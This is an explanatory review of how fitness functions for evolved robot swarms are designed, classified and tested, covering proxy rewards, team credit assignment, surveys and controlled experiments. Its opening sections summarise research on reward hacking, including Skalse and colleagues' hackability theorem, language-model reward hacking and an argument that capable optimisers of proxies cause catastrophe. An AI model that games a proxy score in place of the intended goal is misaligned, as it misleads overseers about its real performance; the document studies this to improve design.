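Skalse and colleagues asked when a designer could be sure that raising a proxy score would never lower the true value. In their example, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each equally valuable. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it never gives the less valuable of two sets of rooms a higher score. If it rewards only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms.

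The safe proxy is safe only because the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose instead that it can clean a room with some probability. Robot P cleans the attic 60% of the time and never cleans any other room, so its proxy score and true value are both 0.6. Robot Q cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, so its proxy score is 0.5 and its true value is 1.5. The proxy ranks P above Q, although Q has the higher true value.

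Skalse and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. For the set of all policies (rules for choosing actions, including random ones), two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof is easiest to follow for policies that can choose a behaviour at random at the start of a trial and keep to it. Suppose a policy lies 70% of the way from worst to best on the proxy but only 40% of the way on true value. Another policy chooses the best behaviour with probability 55% and the worst otherwise, so it lies at 55% on both scales. It scores lower than the first policy on the proxy but higher on true value. To rule out such pairs, every policy has to lie at the same point on both scales, which makes the two rankings identical.

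The theorem extends this to policies that choose their actions from the current state alone, and to any set of them that contains an open set. Roughly, this means the set includes some policy whose action probabilities can all be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. Even the policies that score within a small distance of the best possible score form such a set, so considering only good policies does not avoid the result. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward at each step that depends only on the current state and action. A coverage score meets the reward assumption only if the state records which cells the drones have visited.

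Evolved swarm controllers usually form a much smaller set than the theorem requires. The CPSwarm drones could not sense their position, so a drone had to react the same way wherever its inputs were the same, and changing its behaviour in one corner of the grid also changed it elsewhere. The theorem therefore does not establish whether the coverage score was hackable for those drones. Skalse and colleagues give one infinite set without an open region that allows an unhackable simplification, and another on which the same simplification fails.

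They also prove that for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The warehouse optimiser searched a finite set of 1,700 combinations of settings, but the theorem guarantees only that an unhackable proxy exists, not that the project's script was one. With so few combinations, the project could have compared the script's ranking with the equation's for all of them.

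Under this deliberately strict definition, a pair of policies counts even if no search would ever find them, and a good policy with a low proxy score is treated like a bad policy with a high one, although the latter is much more worrying. Skalse and colleagues stress that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built imperfect proxies and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Skalse and colleagues advise limiting the set of possible policies, limiting the optimisation, or using methods that do not optimise a reward.

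Later work mostly relaxes the definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires a proxy to be correlated with the true reward under an ordinary base policy, and calls it hackable if optimising it gives a lower true reward than the base policy does. The base policy is typical human driving in the paper's traffic example, and could be a hand-written random walk for a search swarm. This standard is more practical because a fitness function could meet it while misranking many controllers. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the idea by training policies against a set of plausible proxies instead of one.

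Other results concern how strongly to optimise. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction as optimisation gets stronger or reverses exactly once. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that optimising almost any proxy people could write down would cause a catastrophe if the optimiser were capable enough, but that a suitable proxy can still improve on current performance if the optimiser's capability is limited enough. Neither paper is about evolving swarms, where mutation and crossover also affect which controllers appear, but they suggest saving controllers throughout a run and judging U for several of them, because the last one may not be the best.

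### Credit within a team

When each robot has its own controller, a good team score does not show which robots earned it. Suppose two drones search an area. Drone 1 covers 60 cells and drone 2 covers 50, including 30 that both cover. The global score G is the number of different cells covered, 60 + 50 − 30 = 80. A robot's difference score is

D = G − (G without that robot)

Without drone 1, the team would have covered 50 cells, so drone 1's D is 30. Without drone 2, it would have covered 60, so drone 2's D is 20. In a second case, drone 2 changes course and covers exactly the same 60 cells as drone 1.

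| | Drone 2's own count | G | D of drone 1 | D of drone 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 2 covers 50 cells, 30 of them shared | 50 | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| Drone 2 covers drone 1's 60 cells | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Selection based on each drone's own count would favour the change, because drone 2 covers ten more cells. But the team covers 20 fewer, and both G and drone 2's difference score fall by 20.

This would hold with other numbers too. The term "G without drone 2" does not depend on anything drone 2 does, so as long as its teammates behave the same, any change drone 2 makes alters its D and G by the same amount. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), Wolpert and Tumer used this argument for any individual score made by subtracting from G something the individual cannot affect. They call such scores factored, meaning that an individual can improve its own score only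 by improving G.

The team score G is also factored, but when every robot receives it, each robot's own contribution is hard to distinguish from everyone else's. Wolpert and Tumer compare it to stock options, which tie employees' pay to the company's results but work better in small companies than in large ones, where employees can hardly see their own effect on the share price. They also want scores to have a good signal-to-noise ratio, meaning that a robot's score depends mostly on its own actions. Agogino and Tumer, in *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-rover Systems*, later called this property learnability. A robot's own count has perfect learnability but is not factored. D is factored, and it usually has much better learnability than G because the subtraction removes much of the teammates' effect.

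Agogino and Tumer tested the three scores in 2004 on ten simulated rovers observing points of interest. Each rover evolved its own population of ten neural networks, and only the closest rover's observation of each point counted towards the team's result. Rovers selected on their own observations improved quickly and then levelled off at a poor result. Those selected on G improved slowly but eventually overtook them, and those selected on D did best by a wide margin. In a harder test, with thirty rovers and points that moved between trials, Agogino and Tumer report that D did up to 600% better than G. They must be comparing gains over rovers moving at random, because the plotted team scores all lie roughly between 1,100 and 1,450.

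Agogino and Tumer (2008), in *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Evolving Coordination*, added faulty sensors and limited communication. They again found that scores that were both factored and learnable outperformed G, by up to 400%, and that the advantage grew as the problem got harder.

Colby and Tumer found that comparing a team with and without a given robot is not always the right way to score that robot. In *Shaping Fitness Functions for Coevolving Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (2012), one task was to spread out, and G was the average distance from each agent to its nearest neighbour. They argue that removing an agent always raises this average, which leaves only small differences for selection to act on. This is probably true in a crowd, but removing an agent far from the others would lower the average. They replaced the missing agent with an imaginary one at a fixed distance from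 its nearest neighbour. Across this task and a rover task, with teams of 10 to 100, difference scores improved team performance by up to 50%. The gain rose to as much as 75% when they also scored each agent as a substitute in the best team found so far.

D ranks a robot's options correctly only while its teammates stay the same. When drone 2 changed course, drone 1's D fell from 30 to 0 although drone 1 had done nothing differently. Robots that evolve separately usually meet different teammates from one trial to the next, and trying them out in a good team helps with this problem. Colby and Tumer later pointed out that nobody had worked out when difference scores make the best actions more likely to win, and derived conditions for it.

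Difference scores also don't add up to the team's result. In the first row of the table they sum to 50, although the team covered 80 cells. The Shapley value, a method of sharing credit from game theory, avoids this by averaging what a robot adds over every order in which the team could be assembled. Drone 1 adds 60 cells if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so it gets 45. Drone 2 adds 50 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so it gets 35, and the two shares sum to 80. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) recommends using credits that sum to the team's result when they serve as learning targets. However, computing Shapley values exactly takes many more evaluations than computing difference scores.

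Although the Shapley value shares credit fairly, selecting on it can reward a change that hurts the team. Suppose drone 2 now covers 60 cells, of which only 15 are new to the team. Its Shapley value rises from 35 to 37.5, while G falls from 80 to 75. D never rewards such a change while the teammates stay the same.

D is still only as good as G. If G counts covered cells without regard to when the drones reach them, D gives a drone full credit for new cells it reaches in the last few seconds. Calculating D also requires an estimate of what the team would have achieved without the robot. A simulator can often provide this estimate, but Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues note in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions* that it is hard to obtain when the formula for G or the state of the whole team is unknown, and propose that the robots use a local estimate instead.

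Another option is to give every member of a team the same score and compare whole teams. *s$^3$* (2026) does this for groups of language-model agents. Eight independent teams attempt each problem, and training reinforces the behaviour that separates successful teams from failed ones. This avoids estimating each agent's contribution, but a problem provides no training signal if all eight teams get the same reward.

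Difference scores can have the same problem. Garrido-Merchán proves that replacing a shared score with D leaves the same joint behaviours stable, meaning that no single agent can improve its score by changing only its own behaviour. If a rock needs three rovers at once, a rover that reaches it alone raises neither G nor its own D, so selection does not favour going there. *Multi-level Fitness Critics for Cooperative Coevolution* (Rockefeller, Khadka and Tumer, 2020) tested rover tasks of this kind. Only teams that used a fitness critic learned. The critic learns from the final scores to estimate how useful each action was in its situation.

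## Surveys: what published fitness functions measure under their task names

A survey can compare fitness functions with the names of their tasks across many projects because the comparison requires only the published papers. Testing whether a function ranks controllers correctly would also require the controllers. Researchers in evolutionary robotics use two schemes to classify fitness functions.

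### Fitness Space

Floreano and Urzelai (2000), in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, place fitness functions along three axes, which they call Fitness Space:

- **Functional or behavioural.** A functional score measures how the controller works, such as the rhythm of its signals to a walking robot's legs. A behavioural score measures the effect, such as the distance the robot covers.
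- **Explicit or implicit.** An explicit function imposes many requirements and an implicit one few. The number of components in the formula is a rough guide.
- **External or internal.** An external score uses something the robot cannot measure for itself, such as its exact distance from an obstacle. An internal score uses only the robot's own sensors or its energy level.

Each choice has a drawback. A purely functional score stays the same if a wheel wears down and the robot starts to veer. A behavioural score would fall, but a robot rewarded for distance may crawl when its designers wanted it to walk. Adding components steers evolution more closely, but designers have to choose their weights, and the extra components can make the bootstrap problem worse.

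Floreano and Urzelai compare two imaginary fitness functions for a walking robot:

f₁ = 2a + b·d

f₂ = c + d

Here *a* rewards a preset leg rhythm, *b* is the distance covered, *c* is motor activity, and *d* is highest when the robot keeps its belly off the floor. The first function is more functional, explicit and external. It may produce an efficient walk, but it probably needs more generations, and it needs equipment to measure distance. The second needs no such equipment, but Floreano and Urzelai warn that it could produce robots that dance without getting far. If every quantity runs from 0 to 1, a robot that dances with *c* = 1 and *d* = 1 scores 2 on the second function, while one that walks steadily with *c* = 0.7 and *d* = 1 scores 1.7.

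Scores for swarms are usually external, meaning they rely on information no single robot has, such as what share of a building the swarm has searched or how many victims the swarm has missed. A simulator has this information, but robots at a real disaster do not, so they could not use the same score to keep evolving there.

Floreano and Urzelai also note that no method exists for deriving a fitness function from a description of the desired result, so designers are left with trial and error. *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (2015) still describes most studies as relying on the designer's expertise and intuition. Software can now help draft fitness functions. *EvoNav* (2026), for example, combines language models with evolutionary search to design reward functions for robot navigation. But if a description omits a condition, the software may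 fill it in wrongly, so a person still has to check the result.

### Seven ways to score foraging

*Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) orders fitness functions on a single scale, by how much a priori knowledge they contain. This is what the designer already knows about how to do the task and builds into the score. The table applies the paper's seven classes to an invented foraging task, in which ten robots with grippers carry objects to a nest marked by a light.

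| Class | A priori knowledge | Possible score for foraging |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | How closely the robots' movements match a human operator's, given the same sensor readings |
| Behavioural | High | Seconds that robots spend facing the nest while holding an object |
| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | Objects picked up, then in later generations objects delivered |
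| Tailored | Moderate | Ten points per object delivered and five per pick-up |
| Environmental incremental | Moderate | Objects delivered, with the objects near the nest at first and farther away later |
| Competitive | Very low to moderate | Objects delivered in a contest with another team |
| Aggregate | Very low | Objects in the nest at the end |

Suppose three teams evolve. The holders each pick up an object, face the nest and never let go. The carriers bring objects to the nest in their grippers. The pushers shove objects into the nest without gripping them.

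| Team | Delivered | Pick-ups | Behavioural score | Tailored score | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holders | 0 | 10 | 2,000 | 50 | 0 |
| Carriers | 6 | 8 | 240 | 100 | 6 |
| Pushers | 9 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 9 |

Each formula selects a different winner. The behavioural score rewards a step towards foraging, so it selects robots that never finish the task. The tailored score includes the assumption that foraging robots use their grippers, so the carriers beat the pushers, even though the pushers deliver the most. The aggregate score favours the pushers, but the designers may have wanted the carriers if the objects are fragile.

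An aggregate score allows strategies that the designer did not specify. In *The Evaluation Cost of Task Specialization in Evolutionary Multi-Robot Systems*, Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues (2026) evolved foraging robots to bring objects across a slope and scored them only on objects delivered. Some controllers for eight robots produced a division of labour. Robots that started near the source pushed objects down the slope, and those that started lower down took them the rest of the way.

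The drawback is that evolution starts slowly. In a similar experiment in *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), robots evolved to do the whole job took 30 generations to score above zero consistently. Robots evolved for only half the job started close to the objects, where they could score even by driving in circles.

The two schemes use "behavioural" in nearly opposite senses. In Floreano and Urzelai's scheme, distance covered is a behavioural measure because it is an effect. In Nelson and colleagues' scheme, it is an aggregate measure of locomotion, and "behavioural" refers to how the robot acts, regardless of what it achieves.

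The classes are also not always clear-cut. In one of Floreano and Urzelai's own experiments, a robot had to switch on a lamp by driving over a black patch, then cross the arena to a grey patch under the lamp. Its score was the share of time it spent on the grey patch with the lamp on. Floreano and Urzelai call this score behavioural, internal and low in constraints. Nelson and colleagues classify it as tailored, although it rewards only the outcome and would fit their description of an aggregate score fairly well.

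A fitness function's class can also depend on the task's name. Nelson and colleagues discuss a robotic blimp scored on its speed. They treat the score as aggregate if the task is movement, but note that it includes avoiding walls only implicitly. Similarly, CPSwarm's coverage score measures completion of a task called "coverage", but only a means of achieving one called "search and rescue".

### What the 2008 survey found

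Nelson and colleagues set out to cover most of the major projects that had tested evolved controllers on real robots. They rewrote the fitness functions in a common notation, sometimes working from a verbal description because the original paper gave no formula. Their tables have 53 entries:

| Class | Entries |
|---|---|
| Tailored | 24 |
| Behavioural | 10 |
| Aggregate | 10 |
| Functional incremental | 5 |
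| Environmental incremental | 2 |
| Competitive | 2 |

Tailored and behavioural functions, which designers make by hand for one task, therefore account for 34 of the 53 entries. Most entries concern robots working alone. The exceptions include three robots moving in formation and a group of connected robots avoiding holes. The tables leave out most work done only in simulation, where CPSwarm evolved its coverage networks.

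All ten aggregate entries date from 2000 to 2004, and Nelson and colleagues see them as part of a shift towards building less knowledge into the score. But nine of the ten are locomotion tasks (walking, rolling or flying), and the other is pushing a ball. Distance travelled captures most of what people mean by locomotion. The outcome of a rescue is much harder to measure, so success with these tasks is weak evidence that a simple outcome score would work there.

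The most complex evolved behaviours in the survey combined three or four simpler ones. In a 1997 experiment by Nolfi, a robot wandered until it found a peg, picked it up, drove to the edge of the arena and dropped it outside. It succeeded in over 90% of attempts, but the scoring procedure was so detailed that it allowed only this one overall solution. Nakamura scored almost the same task in 2000 by how much time was left when the robot finished. The robot began the first stage holding a peg, the second with a peg in front of its gripper, and the third from a random position. The designer still had to know how to break down the task, but this knowledge was in the starting positions, so a survey of formulas would not show it.

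Three or four behaviours was the state of the art in 2008 and may no longer be the limit. Nelson and colleagues also found few experiments that compared fitness functions on the same task, and none that supported a general conclusion about which class works best.

They can't settle this from their counts either, because they expect that most failed attempts went unpublished. Suppose 10 of 100 teams had succeeded with aggregate functions and 24 of 30 with tailored ones. If only successes were published, the survey would contain 10 aggregate and 24 tailored functions, as it does. It would contain the same numbers if 10 of 12 teams had succeeded with aggregate functions and 24 of 200 with tailored ones. The published record therefore doesn't show the failure rate of each class or the formulas that successful teams discarded. A few disappointing results were published, including a winged robot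 that evolved to generate lift but never enough to take off.

### Labels and measures in evolved groups

Papers on groups of robots allow the same comparison. In *QED*, Bossens and Tarapore (2020) give formulas for five common swarm tasks, including aggregation and patrolling. In *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026) evolved controllers for teams of robotic boats that rescue swimmers.

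Other papers labelled as rescue work use evolution, but not to evolve swarm controllers. *Near-Driven Autonomous Rover Navigation in Complex Environments* (2025) evolved a single rover. *Quantum-Based k-Coverage Optimization for UAV-Aided Search-and-Rescue Missions* (2026) used a genetic algorithm to solve a coverage problem for drones. *Joint UAV Activation and Placement for Post-Disaster Wireless Restoration* (2026) used evolution to choose which drones to switch on and where to place them over a damaged city district. The table includes the rover and the coverage problem for comparison. It also includes the connected robots of Trianni and Dorigo (2006), as Nelson and colleagues describe them, and a multi-function swarm, which does several jobs at once.

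| Task label | Source | Quantity scored | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer rescue | Gonzalez and colleagues | Swimmers that at least one boat came close to | Getting them out of the water, and how soon a boat arrives |
| Search and rescue | Jdeed and colleagues (CPSwarm) | Share of cells that any drone visited | Victims, and when the drones reach each cell |
| Search and rescue, one rover | *Near-Driven Autonomous Rover Navigation in Complex Environments* | Survivors found and new area covered | What happens to survivors afterwards |
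| Search and rescue, drone coverage | *Quantum-Based k-Coverage Optimization for UAV-Aided Search-and-Rescue Missions* | The cost of a solution to a k-coverage problem, where k drones should cover each point | How the drones react when they see somebody |
| Foraging | Leopardi and colleagues | Objects delivered in 60 seconds | Collisions and energy use |
| Aggregation | Bossens and Tarapore | Average closeness to the group's centre | Whether the group stays in one place |
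| Patrolling | Bossens and Tarapore | How recently robots visited each cell, averaged over cells and time | Whether an intruder could predict the route |
| Surveillance | Multi-function swarm | Median number of visits per cell | Nearly half of the cells, and the timing of visits |
| Coordinated movement with hole avoidance | Trianni and Dorigo, in Nelson and colleagues | Movement of the worst-scoring robot, or zero if any robot falls into a hole | Whether the group arrives anywhere useful |

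The four rescue rows have little in common beyond the label. One counts approaches to people whose positions the simulator supplies, two mainly measure ground covered, and the rover's score combines people found with ground covered. None measures whether anybody reaches safety. Search and rescue has another meaning in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, where the swarm uses a learned policy and must also form a chain of robots that relays messages from the target back to base.

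Gonzalez and colleagues' simulated sensors detect swimmers up to 100 metres away, and the operating area measures 100 by 60 metres, so a boat near the middle can sense every swimmer from the start. The paper calls the task swimmer rescue rather than search, and it is closer to dividing up a list of known positions than to looking for people lost at sea.

Other task names are used just as loosely. Nelson and colleagues complain that people use "navigation" for moving about without hitting anything, when the word normally means travelling to and from particular places. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) compares its navigation controllers by how many sectors they explore. In *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025), the researchers selected controllers for novelty and then gave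 the resulting behaviours names such as "dispersal" and "milling".

### How a good measure depends on scale

Bossens and Tarapore score aggregation by dividing each robot's distance from the group's centre by the arena's diagonal, subtracting the result from 1, and averaging over robots and time. In their 4-by-4-metre arena, robots scattered at random score about 0.73, two tight clusters one metre apart score about 0.91, and a single cluster whose members average 15 centimetres from its centre scores about 0.97. The score ranks these arrangements sensibly, but a swarm can get most of the available score without forming one group, and a reader who saw only a score of 0.91 could easily think that it had formed one.

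The patrolling score divides the same arena into 100 cells. A visit sets a cell's value to 1, and the value then falls by 0.005 per second. The score is the average value over all cells and the whole trial. If the fall is linear, a cell that is not revisited reaches zero after 200 seconds.

At top speed, the robots need at least four seconds to cross a cell. Ten perfectly coordinated robots could therefore visit every cell once every 40 seconds, which would give a score of 0.9 once the patrol was under way. If they patrolled only half the arena, they would score less than 0.5, so in this case the formula favours patrolling all of it.

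Now suppose the arena has ten times the area, with cells of the same size. A full round takes 400 seconds, so each cell spends half its time at zero and averages 0.25. If the robots ignore half the arena, they visit each remaining cell every 200 seconds. Those cells average 0.5 and the others stay at zero, so the overall score is no longer different from that of a full patrol. A slower decay would make the scores differ again, but a designer who copied the formula along with its label might not notice the problem.

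At either scale, the score is highest when visits to each cell are evenly spaced. Even spacing suits a patrol looking for fires, but an intruder watching the robots could learn when to move.

The robots could leave 49 of the 100 cells unvisited without lowering the median visit count, provided the other 51 got enough visits. If they visited fewer than half the cells, the median would be zero, so an early controller that explored a tenth of the area would get the same score as one that explored a third.

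### Why designers add terms

A long formula may be long for good reasons. Doncieux points out that a fitness function both defines the goal and guides the search. Goal refiners relate to defining the goal, and process helpers to guiding the search. *Beyond black-box optimization* (Doncieux and Mouret, 2014) further divides both kinds into task-specific pressures, which use knowledge of how to solve the task, and task-agnostic pressures, which do not.

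A reward for controllers expected to transfer well from simulation to physical robots is a task-agnostic goal refiner. A reward for behaving differently from the rest of the population is a task-agnostic process helper, because it keeps the search from settling too early on one kind of solution. Doncieux and Mouret found that researchers had proposed many task-agnostic helpers in the preceding years.

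Gonzalez and colleagues used difference scores as process helpers, crediting each boat with the rescues that would not have happened without it. For one team trained only in simulation, they also added a goal refiner. If the boats reached every swimmer within 300 seconds, they earned a bonus for the time left over, which ranked faster complete rescues above slower ones.

It is not always clear whether a term only helps evolution along or also changes the goal. The rover's designers added the reward for covering new area because survivors were too rare to guide evolution early on. Fitness rose slowly for about 50 generations, until some rovers found a survivor. By generation 300, the best rovers typically found three of the four survivors and came near the last before time ran out. The extra reward would change the goal if covering more ground ever added more fitness than reaching the fourth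 survivor. To check this, a reader needs the weights and the size of the arena as well as the list of terms.

### When an omission matters

An entry in the table's last column is a reason to test the robots, because a condition missing from the formula may be handled elsewhere. Gonzalez and colleagues' rescue score has no term for collisions or for leaving the operating area, but the boats follow hand-written rules for both. On the water, a separate safety filter can also override any command that would cause a crash.

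The missing reward for speed may be a problem. Gonzalez and colleagues compared the evolved behaviour with a simple hand-written one, which steered towards the middle of the swimmers it sensed, in three trials on a river with eight boats and 40 simulated swimmers. After 300 seconds, the boats using the evolved behaviour had reached 111 of the 120 swimmers across the three trials, and those using the hand-written one had reached 115. But the evolved behaviour took an average of 503 seconds to reach all 40 swimmers, against 327 for the hand-written one, and was slower in every trial.

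The formula may not have caused the delay. Three trials is a small sample, and the evolved teams also covered less distance, which Gonzalez and colleagues attribute to the difference scores. If the training missions also ended at 300 seconds, selection never acted on what the boats did after that. Trials with four boats showed no consistent difference in speed. Testing whether the score caused the delay would require evolving the same boats with and without a reward for speed, with everything else unchanged.

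## Controlled experiments: changing the fitness function and comparing what evolves

If experimenters evolved the boats twice, once with a reward for speed and once without, they could not compare the two winning teams by their fitness scores, because the two functions measure different things. Jdeed and colleagues had this problem when they compared CPSwarm's coverage and redundancy functions by the scores that each produced. Experimenters need a common measure, but one that a computer can calculate is usually another proxy.

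In *The Effect of Fitness Function Design on Performance in Evolutionary Robotics*, Divband Soorati and Hamann (2015) compared fitness functions from four of Nelson's classes, which differ in how much a priori knowledge the score contains. They used each one to evolve simulated robots on the same tasks, including obstacle avoidance and driving to a goal. The evolutionary method was NEAT, which starts with small neural networks and adds neurons and connections over the generations. They looked at how quickly the runs converged and how well the winning robots could adapt. In cross-comparisons, they also judged robots by fitness functions that had not been used to evolve them.

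A cross-comparison can have two outcomes. Suppose one function counts arrivals at the goal and another also gives points for driving towards it. If the robots evolved with the extra points arrive more often, they win even on the arrivals-only score, so the extra points must have helped the evolutionary search. But if each winner comes first only on the score it was evolved with, as the holders, carriers and pushers would in the foraging example, the functions reward different behaviour, and somebody has to decide which behaviour the task requires.

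Divband Soorati and Hamann concluded that more a priori knowledge can make a task easier, and that researchers should pay more attention to the class of fitness function when they compare studies. But a single robot can avoid obstacles or find a goal, so these tasks show little about how the fitness function affects cooperation.

### Fixed weights and separate objectives

A fitness function with several terms needs weights, which designers rarely know in advance. In *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Trianni and López-Ibáñez compared fixed weights with a method that treats each term as a separate objective. They simulated three tasks and ran evolution 20 times under each condition.

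In the first task, a single robot had to drive round a looping maze. The fitness function came from a 1994 experiment by Floreano and Mondada, who evolved controllers directly on a physical robot. That robot could not measure its own position, so the formula uses only wheel speeds and distance sensors:

score = average over time of (speed × clearance)

Speed is highest when both wheels turn fast and at the same rate, and clearance is highest when the sensors detect nothing nearby. Neither term measures whether the robot gets round the maze.

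Trianni and López-Ibáñez also tried a weighted sum, w · speed + (1 − w) · clearance, with five values of w between 0.2 and 0.8. The invented numbers below show how the weight can determine the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Speed | Clearance | Sum, w = 0.2 | Sum, w = 0.5 | Sum, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering in an open spot | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Following a wall | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
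| Spinning away from walls | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Driving flat out into walls | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Dithering beside a wall | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Loitering scores highest at a weight of 0.2, spinning at 0.5 and driving at full speed at 0.8. Wall-following doesn't score highest at any weight, because either loitering or spinning always scores higher.

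The alternative is to compare behaviours by Pareto dominance. One behaviour dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Wall-following dominates dithering because it is faster and stays farther from obstacles. Nothing in the table dominates any of the four behaviours other than dithering, so those four make up the Pareto front. Trianni and López-Ibáñez's algorithm favours candidates that extend the range of combinations of scores the population can match or beat. Wall-following would survive because nothing else in the table reaches a speed of 0.5 with a clearance above 0.70.

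The real runs gave similar results. With w at 0.2, evolution produced robots that avoided obstacles and did little else. At 0.6 and 0.8, it mainly produced robots that drove fast without avoiding obstacles. Trianni and López-Ibáñez describe these as local optima, so the search may not have found the behaviour with the highest sum.

The original formula produced robots that spun on the spot at every obstacle, always in the same direction. This was quick because they never had to choose which way to turn, but the maze bends both ways, and the robots got trapped in parts of it. They all visited less than 20% of the maze. When speed and clearance were separate objectives, many solutions followed walls and explored far more of the maze. The weighted sums produced wall-followers only occasionally.

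The comparison used the share of the maze that each robot visited, which did not affect selection under any condition. On the original fitness formula, the method with separate objectives had no advantage, and its runs less often reached both high speed and high clearance. Comparing fitness scores alone would therefore have favoured the robots that got stuck.

When the objectives are kept apart, each run ends with a set of controllers, and the designer still has to choose one. Some are useless, including ones that make the robots sit still in the open. But the designer can choose after watching what the robots do, which is easier than guessing the right weight beforehand.

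In the second task, flocking, ten robots started within a circle of 1 metre radius and had to travel as a group. One objective was how far the group's centre moved, and the other was how close the robots were to that centre at the end. Evolution usually did much worse when the objectives were combined with equal weights than when they were kept separate, because low weights on motion led it towards tight, stationary clusters.

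Here the formula ranked the behaviours correctly. With equal weights, a perfect cluster that stands still scores 0.5, while a flock that reaches 0.8 on both objectives scores 0.8. But even with a weight of 0.8 on motion, where standing still scores at most 0.2, some runs ended in motionless clusters because the search got stuck. None of the five weights reliably prevented this. With separate objectives, every run found at least one flock with reasonably good motion and cohesion.

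In the third task, six robots had to switch off 18 beacons scattered over a round arena. A beacon went out only when enough robots were within 25 centimetres of it at the same time. In single-objective evolution, fitness was the share of beacons switched off. The alternative added a second objective, the average share of beacons that each robot visited. This was meant to keep robots from waiting forever at the first beacon.

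Both methods did about equally well when two robots could switch off a beacon. When it took three, most single-objective runs had a severe bootstrap problem and their fitness did not improve, while every run with the second objective produced a workable strategy. This is the most convincing of the three comparisons because both methods were judged by the share of beacons switched off, which is what the single-objective method selected for.

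Trianni and López-Ibáñez did not test a weighted sum of beacons switched off and beacons visited, so the improvement may have come from the extra information about visits, from keeping the objectives separate, or from both.

### Rewarding behaviour that is new

Separate objectives still reward progress on something the designer chose. Novelty search, devised by Lehman and Stanley, drops that reward and selects controllers that behave unlike any earlier ones. Gomes and colleagues believe they were the first to apply it to evolving robot swarms.

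The experimenter first chooses a behaviour measure, a list of numbers that describes what the swarm did. The computer compares each new list with those of the current population and of an archive of past behaviours. A candidate's novelty is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

novelty(x) = (1/k) · (dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μ_k))

Here μ₁ to μ_k are the neighbours' lists. Selection then works as usual, with novelty in place of fitness. Gomes and colleagues set k to 15 and gave each candidate a 2% chance of entering the archive.

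For example, let k be 2 and describe each swarm by the robots' average distance from their common centre, in metres, halfway through the trial and at the end. Three swarms so far have the lists (1.0, 0.5), (1.0, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.5). A new swarm with (0.9, 0.6) is 0.1 away from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 0.1. A swarm that drives out to the walls and stays there, with (1.4, 1.3), has a novelty of about 0.85. Novelty search would strongly favour the swarm at the walls, even if the task is to gather in one place and that swarm is the worst at it.

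Gomes and colleagues tried two tasks, the first of which was aggregation, or gathering. Seven simulated robots started scattered over a 3 by 3 metre arena and could sense one another only within 25 centimetres. The fitness function rewarded a small average distance from the centre at the end of the trial. Novelty search used that distance, the number of separate clusters, or both, recorded every five seconds. The researchers ran each method 30 times, for 250 generations of 200 controllers each.

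Novelty search using both measures reached about the same best fitness scores as fitness-based evolution, and was ahead from roughly generation 5 to generation 40. The evolved behaviours differed more than the scores. Fitness-based evolution typically produced robots that drove in large circles and stopped when they met, leaving again if the cluster was small. Novelty search also found that solution, but some of its swarms first drove to the walls and followed them until they met other robots.

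Driving to the walls moves the robots farther apart and lowers their score, so fitness-based evolution rarely explored this behaviour. Two groups of successful behaviours in which the robots first spread out made up about 0.3% of the behaviours explored by fitness-based evolution, compared with 5.4% for novelty search with the distance measure.

In the second task, five robots had to share a charging station that could hold only one at a time. Each robot started with 1,000 units of energy and used 5 per second standing still or 10 at full speed. The trial lasted 250 seconds, so every robot needed to recharge at least once. The fitness function was

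score = 0.9 · (share of robots alive at the end) + 0.1 · (average energy over the trial, as a share of the maximum)

Gomes and colleagues added the energy term because only about 1% of random controllers kept even one robot alive to the end in any of ten trials. Without it, evolution would have had almost nothing to select on at first. But the term also rewards standing still. Robots that drive at full speed and never find the station die after 100 seconds, and their swarm scores 0.02. Robots that stand still have no chance of finding the station, but they last 200 seconds and their swarm scores 0.04.

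Evolution can also get stuck at a slightly higher score, where a single robot finds the station and never leaves. That robot adds 0.18 to the score while the other four die. If it starts to leave before the others can use the station, the swarm may lose those points. The best swarms scored about 0.98, so sharing the station scores far higher than either trap, but evolution has to get past the traps first.

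Fitness-based evolution came close to the maximum in ten of its 30 runs. In another ten, it found no viable solution, and the robots either saved energy until they died or let one robot keep the station. Novelty search did significantly better when its behaviour measure was the number of survivors and the average energy of the living robots. Its best controllers consistently kept four or five robots alive.

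Those two quantities are nearly the same as the terms of the fitness function. Gomes and colleagues also tried a longer list that added the robots' speed and their distance from the station. Novelty search did significantly worse with this list, because it could keep finding new combinations of speed and distance in swarms where nearly all the robots died. The designer therefore still needs to understand the task to choose the behaviour measure, but no longer has to know which values are good or in what order the robots should learn things.

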